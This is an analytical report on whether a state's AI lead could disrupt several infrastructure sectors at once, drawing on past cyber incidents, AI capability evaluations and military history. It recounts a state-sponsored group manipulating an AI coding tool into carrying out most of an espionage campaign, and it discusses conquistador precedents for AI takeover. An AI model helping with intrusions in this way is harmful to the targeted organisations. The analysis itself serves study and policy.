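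Maersk's chairman later said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Other victims took longer to recover. TNT Express still had widespread delays a month after the attack because its staff had gone back to doing some tasks by hand, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*. Columbia University's case study of Maersk, *NotPetya* (2022), stresses the value of a good data recovery plan and of dividing a network into segments so that an infection in one cannot easily reach the others.

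In *Small and Unthreatening*, Johansmeyer (2026) compares NotPetya with two other outbreaks, Yaha and WannaCry, and finds that the financial damage was far more limited and reversible than people had feared. The finding suits his case for the American military to use cyber operations more, but the damage totals support it. The $10 billion in damage attributed to NotPetya was about one eight-thousandth of the world's output in 2017. However, money is a poor measure of some harms, particularly when hospitals are among the victims, as they were in 2024.

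### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's software watches computers for intruders. According to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024), a faulty update to it crashed 8.5 million Windows devices on 19 July 2024, less than 1 percent of those in use. Yet the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list and about three-quarters of the leading health care companies and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). So few crashed computers could disrupt so many companies because large companies buy this kind of software and install it on the machines they most need to protect.

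Parametrix, which models and insures losses from cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix, 2024). Health care lost $1.94 billion, banking $1.15 billion and airlines about $860 million, according to Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes* reported that Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide total could reach $15 billion.

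The average loss ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. An airline that cannot check in passengers has to cancel flights, whereas a factory can often keep running with some of its office computers down. Counting the sectors an outage affects therefore overstates how many it stops.

ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the copies of its software on customers' machines, were back online by 24 July. If the same share of the crashed computers had recovered, about 250,000 were still down after five days. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems.

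| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Malware, attributed to Russia, that spread by itself | Faulty software update |
| Sectors with large reported losses | Shipping, parcel delivery, pharmaceuticals, building materials, food, consumer goods | Health care, banking, airlines |
| Estimated cost | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, perhaps $15 billion worldwide |
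| Recovery | Ten days for Maersk to rebuild its systems, more than a month for TNT Express | More than 97 percent of sensors back within five days |

CrowdStrike quickly identified what had gone wrong and had strong reasons to help its customers. A hostile state that gained control of a similar security product could hide the cause, destroy data as NotPetya did, and attack again during repairs, so recovery from a deliberate attack of the same size would probably take longer than five days. But the attacker would first have to break into a company that specializes in detecting intruders.

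The outage also resembles the failure of the hypothetical product in the earlier calculation, which could stop five sectors at once. But the outage interrupted parts of several sectors, and many companies in them kept working.

### Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure

Neither event shows whether a hostile state is preparing to attack several sectors. The best evidence of that is *pre-positioning*, which means gaining and keeping covert access to an adversary's systems in peacetime for use in a later crisis. According to CSIS, the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had persistent access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Analysts assessed this as preparation for disruption during a crisis.

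Katherine Sutton (2026), a Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, said in July that Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, were attacking American systems every day and had shown intent and capability. Her department wants money for cyber operations, but her description of the intrusions agrees with CSIS's.

Pre-positioning makes a simultaneous attack easier because the hackers can spread the work over years. Suppose a group has one foothold in each of four sectors, and each foothold has a 50 percent chance of going undetected until the crisis. All four would survive about 6 percent of the time. With three footholds per sector, at least one would survive in every sector about 59 percent of the time. These figures assume that defenders find each foothold separately, although in practice discovering one can show them how to find the rest.

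An attacker also needs more than access to disrupt a service. A hacker who can log in to a water company's network may not be able to stop its pumps, and even if the hacker can, operators may be able to run them by hand. No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has shut down services in all four sectors, or that it could.

Chinese hackers have also looked for technology services that many companies rely on. According to CSIS, Microsoft reported in 2025 that another group, Silk Typhoon, had tried to break into IT suppliers, remote management tools and cloud applications, and had used stolen credentials to reach their customers. One such intrusion could open many companies' networks, much as one faulty update crashed many companies' computers.

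Governments have trouble deterring intruders who have not yet done any damage. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends responding sooner to intrusions that fall short of an armed attack, including through economic and diplomatic measures. It also calls for clearer signals about which operations might count as a threat or use of force under international law.

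China gained this access without leading in AI, though a lead could help it find more footholds and hide them better.

### Russia's operations against Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the best test so far of whether a capable state would use cyberattacks to disable a country in wartime. Ukraine's military used a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, and as the invasion began, Russian hackers disabled thousands of the network's modems. The attack also affected the energy sector in Germany, where it cut the remote connection to wind turbines.

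The wider collapse that many people expected did not happen. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that, as of the war's second year, Russia had not launched an all-out cyberwar against Ukraine or its Western supporters. It attributes this to Ukrainian determination, the nature of cyber operations and Russia's preference for spreading misinformation to weaken foreign support for Kyiv.

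In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Wilde puts less weight on restraint. He describes Russia's cyberattacks as relentless but thinks they achieved no discernible military or political objective, and instead united Ukrainians and their supporters against Moscow. He compares them to bombing civilian infrastructure, which has rarely forced a society to submit.

Jon Bateman of Carnegie found that Russia's cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, as Just Security reports. The operators had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods.

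If Russia held back, the war is weak evidence about what a more determined state could do. If it ran out of prepared tools and skilled people, better AI could have kept the attacks going. But if the attacks mainly hardened resistance, more of them would not have brought Russia closer to winning. These explanations can all be partly right, and none of them rules out serious disruption to civilians. They count most strongly against the idea that disruption would produce surrender.

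### Sulmeyer's three constraints

In his July 2026 RAND paper, Sulmeyer identifies three constraints that help explain why operations like Russia's disappoint. He argues that these constraints have kept almost all publicly known operations tactical, meaning that they lacked the broad and sustained effects that would make them strategic. He expects AI to affect all three constraints, but unequally.

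Attackers have struggled to predict what an operation will do. NotPetya, for example, damaged companies far from Ukraine and, by Russia's own account, computers in Russia. AI could help an attacker map a network and rehearse on a copy of it. But the attacker also needs to know whether a hospital's generator will start and which trucking firms depend on a port's software. Often nobody has written that information down, so even a better AI model would have no records to draw on.

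Governments keep their hacking tools and their access to target networks secret by dividing knowledge of them among small groups of cleared people. A general planning a campaign may not know that a useful tool exists, and the hackers who built it may not know about the campaign. AI could help people with clearance coordinate, but it does not change who is allowed to see a secret. A government could give one AI system access to all of these secrets, but a spy who got into that system would then have them too.

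A sophisticated, large-scale attack needs many experts. Sulmeyer considers the need for experts the constraint that has most limited the strategic results of cyber operations, and the one that AI agents will do most to relieve. *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare* explains that a tool built for one target depends on particular access and often cannot be reused, so every new target needs more expert work. Just Security expects that a single deployment of autonomous hacking agents might do the work of an entire organisation and attack a whole sector's targets in parallel.

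If Sulmeyer is right, AI will increase the number of targets a state can attack more than it improves the state's control over the results. That would make disruption across several sectors more likely, as well as accidental damage, including to the attacker's own economy and to countries outside the conflict.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that automation probably would not make a "cyber Pearl Harbor" more likely. It expects AI to let state hackers work faster but at a greater risk of getting caught or making mistakes, and it thinks the loss of effectiveness would probably outweigh the gain in efficiency. This argument is strongest for an attacker who must stay hidden for years, as Volt Typhoon tried to do. It is weaker once a war has begun, because an attacker who no longer cares about discovery can accept many mistakes.

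Cardon and Harry (2026) observe in *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations* that cyberattacks in recent conflicts have disrupted and deceived, but have rarely combined to produce a lasting advantage. They attribute this to commanders lacking a mature method for arranging individual attacks in time, space and purpose towards a strategic goal. More hackers would not solve that problem. An AI planner might eventually help, as the agent in the Red Kraken exercise was meant to suggest, but it would have few successful campaigns to learn from.

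### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some evidence already suggests that AI reduces the need for skilled people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described suspicious activity the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into helping. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

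If those figures are right and human labour was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But the remaining 10 to 20 percent may have included the hardest decisions. The hackers breached only a small number of the organisations, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), and they were spying rather than disrupting services.

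The account warrants caution. The figures come from Anthropic, which had access to the activity on its own service, and outsiders cannot easily check how it calculated the share of work done by AI. Anthropic also sells the model involved and had recently argued that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity, an argument the case supported. But disclosing that hackers had misused its product was embarrassing as well as useful, so the company is unlikely to have invented the account outright.

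The campaign also did not test whether AI can attack the most important infrastructure. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes one expert, Halstead, calling that "a very high capability bar" because a cyberattack involves many different tasks in unfamiliar environments. Another, Jánošík, said AI was still far from acting without a person giving it a purpose. A state's hackers would supply the purpose, so his point applies mainly to rogue AI.

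### A simulated attack on a company network

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on the same 32-step simulated attack it later used to compare open and closed models. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

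The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. On a second network, designed to resemble one that controls industrial equipment, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and failed, but the newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

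The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because the suite has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them.

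The simulated networks are easier to attack than most important targets. They have no active defenders and lack some common security tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The missing penalty also makes repeated attempts look more useful than they would be in practice. A hacker with a 30 percent chance of success can try again in the simulation, while a failed attempt on a real bank may lead its staff to close the way in.

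In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which provided evidence from outside the laboratory. According to CSIS, these OpenAI models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws. Breaking into one technology company is still far short of disrupting several sectors.

Hodgson, Horton and Malone warned in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2025) that nobody knew exactly what AI-enabled attacks would be able to do, or when. The 2026 results reduce that uncertainty for poorly defended networks, but much of it remains for power grids and payment systems.

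### How financial authorities responded to Mythos

Financial authorities reacted within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The British government wrote in April that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model its institute had assessed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Is Striking Fear Into The Heart Of Banks* reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were discussing the model with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At the April meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, central bankers and other financial leaders raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth or debt, according to Kempe of the Atlantic Council.

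Canada's banking regulator named Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in an email to bank technology chiefs, Stanciuc reported in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026). The regulator warned that advanced AI could leave institutions less time to find and fix weaknesses, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). India's finance minister said banks' existing defences might not be enough, and Australia's securities regulator told financial firms to strengthen theirs, Das and Panda reported in *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (2026).

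Others were calmer. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* quoted Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, saying that Mythos was not causing panic, and reported that European supervisors were not yet overly concerned. The Banco de España said in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that Mythos might prove no better than existing tools, but considered it another step in a steady improvement that would help attackers as well as legitimate users.

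The IMF made the most detailed argument in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (May 2026). It reasoned that banks run common software and use the same service providers, so a model that finds flaws quickly could expose many of them at once. If several institutions lost their systems at the same time, payments might stop, customers might lose confidence and banks might have to sell assets cheaply to raise cash. The resulting panic could do more harm than the damage to the computers.

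*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer note published in June, identifies this scale, rather than new kinds of attack, as the main danger. It recommends limiting how far a breach can spread, improving recovery, and involving all of government and the private sector, because the risk crosses sectors and individual firms have too little incentive to pay to reduce it.

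These warnings are good evidence that people responsible for banks believe in the shared-dependency mechanism. They are much weaker evidence about a hostile state's AI lead, because the authorities were worried about an American model and anyone who might obtain a similar one. They also concern finance far more than water or electricity. The IMF identified two temporary protections: few people had access to such models, and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code.

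### Early access, patches and old equipment

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start. NDTV Profit reported that a programme called Project Glasswing let Amazon, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other partners, along with about 40 more organisations, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. According to Anthropic, some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. Shared dependencies can also help defenders, because repairing one flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix.

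Even allies of the country that leads in AI can have to wait for access to its models. Several large American banks had the model by 20 April, but senior European banking and regulatory sources told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution with access, according to CNA.

The head start may also be short. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. If that lag applied to Mythos, anyone could download a model of similar ability between August and November 2026, though such a large jump may take longer to match.

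Several months would be enough for some defenders to repair most of their vulnerable systems, but not for others. Suppose a cloud provider repairs half of its remaining vulnerable systems each month. After four months, only 6 percent would still be vulnerable. A utility whose old equipment has to keep running might repair only 10 percent of what remains each month, which would leave 66 percent vulnerable after four months and 48 percent after seven.

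Banks have old equipment too, and replacing it takes time and money. Pape reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) that the European Central Bank told banks in May to fix their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, as the case of GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed.

CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence, because attackers and defenders have so many different goals. AI makes the digital world larger and harder to protect, but it could also reduce the number of connections that defenders have to monitor. It could replace careless employees with systems that have their own weaknesses.

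*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-enabled cyber operations can rival physical weapons. Homeland Security Newswire reported that Burdette and colleagues are optimistic about military networks in the long run. The two views need not conflict, because other targets may stay vulnerable for years.

Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in April that the first to adopt AI would gain an advantage in cyberspace over those who follow quickly. Danzig's point in ChinaTalk that this advantage is perishable applies to both sides. If a hostile state had built Mythos first and kept it secret, its own banks would have had months to make early repairs and American banks would have had none. This is the clearest way that a rival's lead in AI, and not just AI itself, could make a country's infrastructure more vulnerable.

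### Reach, simultaneity and duration

A single failure can reach many sectors, but no one controlled the most widespread ones. CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by accident, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Volt Typhoon appears to have chosen its targets more carefully, and it has not caused comparable disruption. No publicly known operation has reached as widely while also letting the attacker choose which sectors fail and when.

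The CrowdStrike outage also shows that failures can start at almost the same time. But electricity and telephone networks largely kept working, so repair crews could call each other and turn on the machines they were fixing. So neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike update showed how long recovery would take without those services, and the strong version of the multi-sector claim depends on that.

The disruption lasted from days to several weeks. To make it last longer, an attacker would have to break systems again as defenders restored them. If each repair takes five days and each new attack then takes 30 days to prepare, a system is down for five days in every 35, or 14 percent of the time. If AI cut the preparation to five days, the system would be down half the time. If defenders then used AI to halve their repair time, it would be down a third of the time.

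Russia seems to have struggled to keep up such a pace in 2022, when its operators used up their best tools within weeks. Replacing tools quickly takes the kind of expert work that Sulmeyer expects AI to make easier, and a state well ahead in AI might replace them faster than its victims could repair the damage. Nobody has yet demonstrated this against a defended country.

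## Comparisons with military history

People on both sides of the argument look for precedents in earlier weapons and wars. These precedents are most useful for judging whether a lead lasts and whether its holder can turn it into power. Most involve a single kind of warfare, so they are weak evidence about whether finance, energy and communications would fail together.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

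The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For those four years, only the United States could make the weapon, which is the closest modern equivalent to the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, officials and experts regularly compare the arrival of the bomb with the possible arrival of superintelligence, but the institute finds the comparison only partly useful.

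The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, so a single team would have needed over three months to assemble all 50. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The United States invented the bomb years before it had a force that could fight a nuclear war. A state that led in AI would not face quite the same delay, because it could run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed.

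In May 1949 an American military committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people (the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million while winning the Second World War) and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it concluded that the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

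The Harmon estimate is the part of this history most relevant to the claim that a lead in AI could disrupt many sectors at once. An atomic bomb destroys a city's power supply, railways, factories and telephone exchanges together, so the attacker does not need to find a dependency they share. The committee assumed simultaneous destruction in dozens of cities and still did not expect it to be decisive.

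The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not prevent the Soviet Union from using coercion. On 24 June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western half of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. In July the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. American and British crews supplied the city by air, delivering about 2.3 million tons on some 278,000 flights. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

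Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948 although he had no atomic bomb and the United States had about 50, so the American monopoly did not give Washington control over him. His forces did not shoot down the supply aircraft, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb, but he could equally have feared another long conventional war. At most, the blockade shows that a nuclear monopoly may limit how far an opponent will go without stopping it from acting.

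The atomic monopoly also did not enable the United States to stop rivals from building their own bombs. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and continued its bomb programme. Some Americans suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could finish, but Truman's government did not. This history fits poorly with the dominance doctrine, which holds that the leader in AI will shut down every rival programme by threat or force. A more ruthless government might have tried, but it would have had the same small stockpile and faced the same Soviet army in the middle of Europe.

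#### The surprise of August 1949

In the summer of 1949, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. A CIA report dated 20 September repeated those dates, three weeks after the Soviets had tested a bomb in Kazakhstan.

By then, American and British weather aircraft had collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. The Modern War Institute recounts that some senior officials still "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the monopoly was over, and accepted it only after seeing further intelligence. Espionage had helped shorten the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one used on Nagasaki.

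An AI lead would be harder to observe than a nuclear one. The Modern War Institute doubts that any equivalent of the paper filters that detected the first Soviet atomic test will exist when someone first builds superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually. A country could therefore fall behind without knowing it. A hostile state in the lead might also attack because it believed it was a year ahead, just as its victim was catching up, or it might hold back because it could not tell whether it was ahead.

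#### Decisive weapons and decisive influence

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how little influence military superiority can bring. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads but has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

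He compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States could threaten to use nuclear weapons, so by Fearon's logic it should have had far more influence than it did. The Soviet Union relied on the threat of its army instead. This suggests that a state targeted by a hostile power with a decisive lead in AI may have other ways to threaten its opponent, even if it has no nuclear weapons.

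Cyber operations might give a state more everyday influence than atomic bombs did. American leaders could use the bomb only by killing tens of thousands of people and taking responsibility for it. A hostile state could use an AI-enabled cyberweapon to stop a port for three days and deny having done it. A threat to do this is easier to carry out, but the victim also has less reason to give in, since losing a port for three days does much less harm than losing a city.

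### The Gulf War of 1991

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage he expects from superintelligence. According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of online notes on the essays, his point is that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years brought total dominance over an enemy with similar numbers.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Few people expected an easy victory, even at the Pentagon. Iraq had 900,000 soldiers, modern fighter aircraft and months to dig in, according to American Heritage. Malkasian (2021) writes that coalition aircraft destroyed about a fifth of the Iraqi troops, tanks and armoured personnel carriers before the ground campaign, which lasted 100 hours. He puts coalition deaths at 240, or roughly one soldier in 3,700, compared with two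 to five in every 100 in most earlier wars. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, gives a slightly higher figure, 292, with about half of the deaths from causes other than enemy action. It also lists 3,300 Iraqi tanks destroyed and 31 coalition tanks destroyed or disabled.

These results show that a large technological lead can produce an extremely one-sided battle, but not how much of the result came from technology. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition lost so few troops because its advanced weapons let it exploit the mistakes of badly trained opponents, and that neither the weapons nor the mistakes would have been enough alone. The coalition also had half a year to assemble its forces without interference.

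The lead in Aschenbrenner's example is also far longer than the gaps in today's AI measurements. If a country were eight months ahead, its AI would have to advance technology at 30 times the normal rate to open a gap of 20 years before its rival's research accelerated too. With a lead of four months and a gap of 30 years, the rate would have to be 90 times normal. The country would then have designs 20 or 30 years ahead but would still lack the factories and trained crews that the coalition had in 1991. People who expect superintelligence may accept such rates, but the Gulf War only illustrates what a lead of decades could do and isn't evidence that AI will create one.

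The bombing of Iraq did, however, cause several sectors to fail together. Coalition aircraft disabled most of the country's electricity generation, along with telephone exchanges, bridges and oil refineries. Pumps and sewage plants that had not been bombed also stopped, because they depended on electricity. The coalition achieved this with weeks of air attacks and almost complete control of the sky, against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

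In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition achieved the withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait that it had demanded, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that the first states to use AI well on the battlefield could win or hold territory against non-nuclear opponents, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He regards this as an ordinary advantage of military technology, far smaller than the change nuclear weapons brought.

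### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Sixteenth-century conquests support the idea that even a small lead could be decisive. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines three commanders who defeated much larger powers with only a modest technological advantage. He focuses on whether an AI system could take over the world, but the same reasoning could apply to a hostile state with somewhat better AI than its rivals.

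| Commander | Campaign | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, 1,000 at the end | Defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Captured the Inca emperor and later the capital; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Captured ports that controlled much of the region's trade |

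Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains these victories. He argues that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised conquest elsewhere. Pizarro, for instance, seems to have learned from Cortés to seize the emperor.

Other users of the forum where he posted the essay objected that he had underrated disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, cited historical writing by Alfred Crosby, Charles Mann and Jared Diamond. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his heir, and the struggle to succeed them became the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no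 better than the Incas'. Africans were less vulnerable to European diseases, and African diseases killed Europeans.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had found his main allies and captured the Aztec emperor. Even if disease had killed 90 percent of the Spaniards' opponents, he added, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people and leaders may no longer be able to organise a defence, so it is not simply ten times weaker. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three long history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says the reading left his overall opinion unchanged.

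Local allies are a more serious problem for the comparison than disease. By AI Impacts' own figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors joined about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so roughly 99 percent of Cortés's army was not Spanish. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall credits disease and indigenous allies with much of what the conquistadors had claimed for themselves. Cortés won mostly by leading one part of Mexico against another. Kokotajlo can reply that winning over those allies was the skill he had in mind. But a hostile state could copy Cortés only if large groups inside the target country wanted to fight beside it, and better AI would not guarantee that.

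Afonso is Kokotajlo's strongest case, because neither plague nor civil war helped him and his enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. His case is also the most relevant to disruption across sectors, because he seized ports through which many countries' trade had to pass instead of trying to conquer empires. That is close to attacking a shared dependency. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and merchants who could still send spices to Egypt through the Red Sea were able to recover.

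Kokotajlo says he did not pick only the cases that suited him. He chose Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a similar story would exist from about the same time, and then found Afonso. This is better than choosing all three for their results, but he was still looking for a success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and four survived. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off southern China in 1521 and 1522. An estimate of how often a small advantage is enough would have to include such failures.

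The Aztecs had never seen horses, steel or guns before the Spanish arrived, and they had two years to respond. China and the United States, by contrast, study each other's AI models as soon as they appear, and the follower has usually matched the leader's models within months.

### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, is the standard example of a breakthrough that rivals soon copied. It carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four guns of that size, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship second-rate, including those in Britain's own fleet, then the largest in the world. Germany's first ship of the new type entered service in October 1909, so being first gave Britain a lead of less than three years. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships and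 Germany about 15.

Michael Horowitz studied this kind of case, though not AI itself, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that an innovation spreads quickly among rich states when it mainly requires money, and more slowly when armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Battleships required a great deal of money, which Germany had, and fairly modest changes to its navy.

AI has both features, since models are cheap to copy but armies are slow to adopt them. A hostile state's lead might therefore be short in software and long in military use. Cyber operations need little reorganisation, so the *Dreadnought* comparison suggests a short lead there.

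The *Dreadnought* also made Britain's lead in older battleships worth less, even though Britain had built the ship. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could likewise reduce the advantage of being highly digitised, since the most digitised country has the most software to repair. Britain stayed ahead because its shipyards could build more of the new ships than Germany's could. In AI, the equivalent of shipyard capacity may be the number of chips and data centres a country has.

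The comparison with the dreadnought fails if AI research speeds itself up. Having one dreadnought did not help British engineers design the next in half the time, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to accelerate its own development in this way. Secrecy is another difference, because Germany could see the new ship, while a state might hide an advanced AI model. However, a thief can copy a model in hours, far less time than Germany needed to build a dreadnought.

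### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The Modern War Institute compares the shock this caused with the reaction to DeepSeek's low-cost models and uses both to show how hard it is to judge a rival's technology from outside.

The "missile gap" is a warning against overestimating a rival, the opposite of the mistake that American agencies had made in 1949. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.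 The true number was about four, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

The false belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles strengthened political support for a large American missile programme. When Washington corrected it by publicly revealing how weak the Soviet force was, Khrushchev had more reason to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. A mistaken belief about a Chinese AI lead could do similar harm. Published tests make such a mistake less likely for public models, but not for secret ones.

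In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a long, uncertain period before AGI would be more dangerous than rapid development that others could observe. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, because he thinks developers who move fast are tempted to neglect safety and security.

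The missile gap supports Kreps's point about uncertainty but not the one about speed. Satellites corrected the American estimate of Soviet missiles, which faster missile development would not have done. Satellites are less useful for assessing AI, because their photographs can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or running a shopping website.

American agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came in 1949, then in the "missile gap" predicted a Soviet missile force more than 100 times too large. Because the two errors ran in opposite directions, they are a reason for caution about any rule of thumb for judging warnings about a rival. Anyone who relies on only one of these cases will either believe too many warnings about China, if the case is the bomb, or discount them too heavily, if it is the missile gap.

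### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

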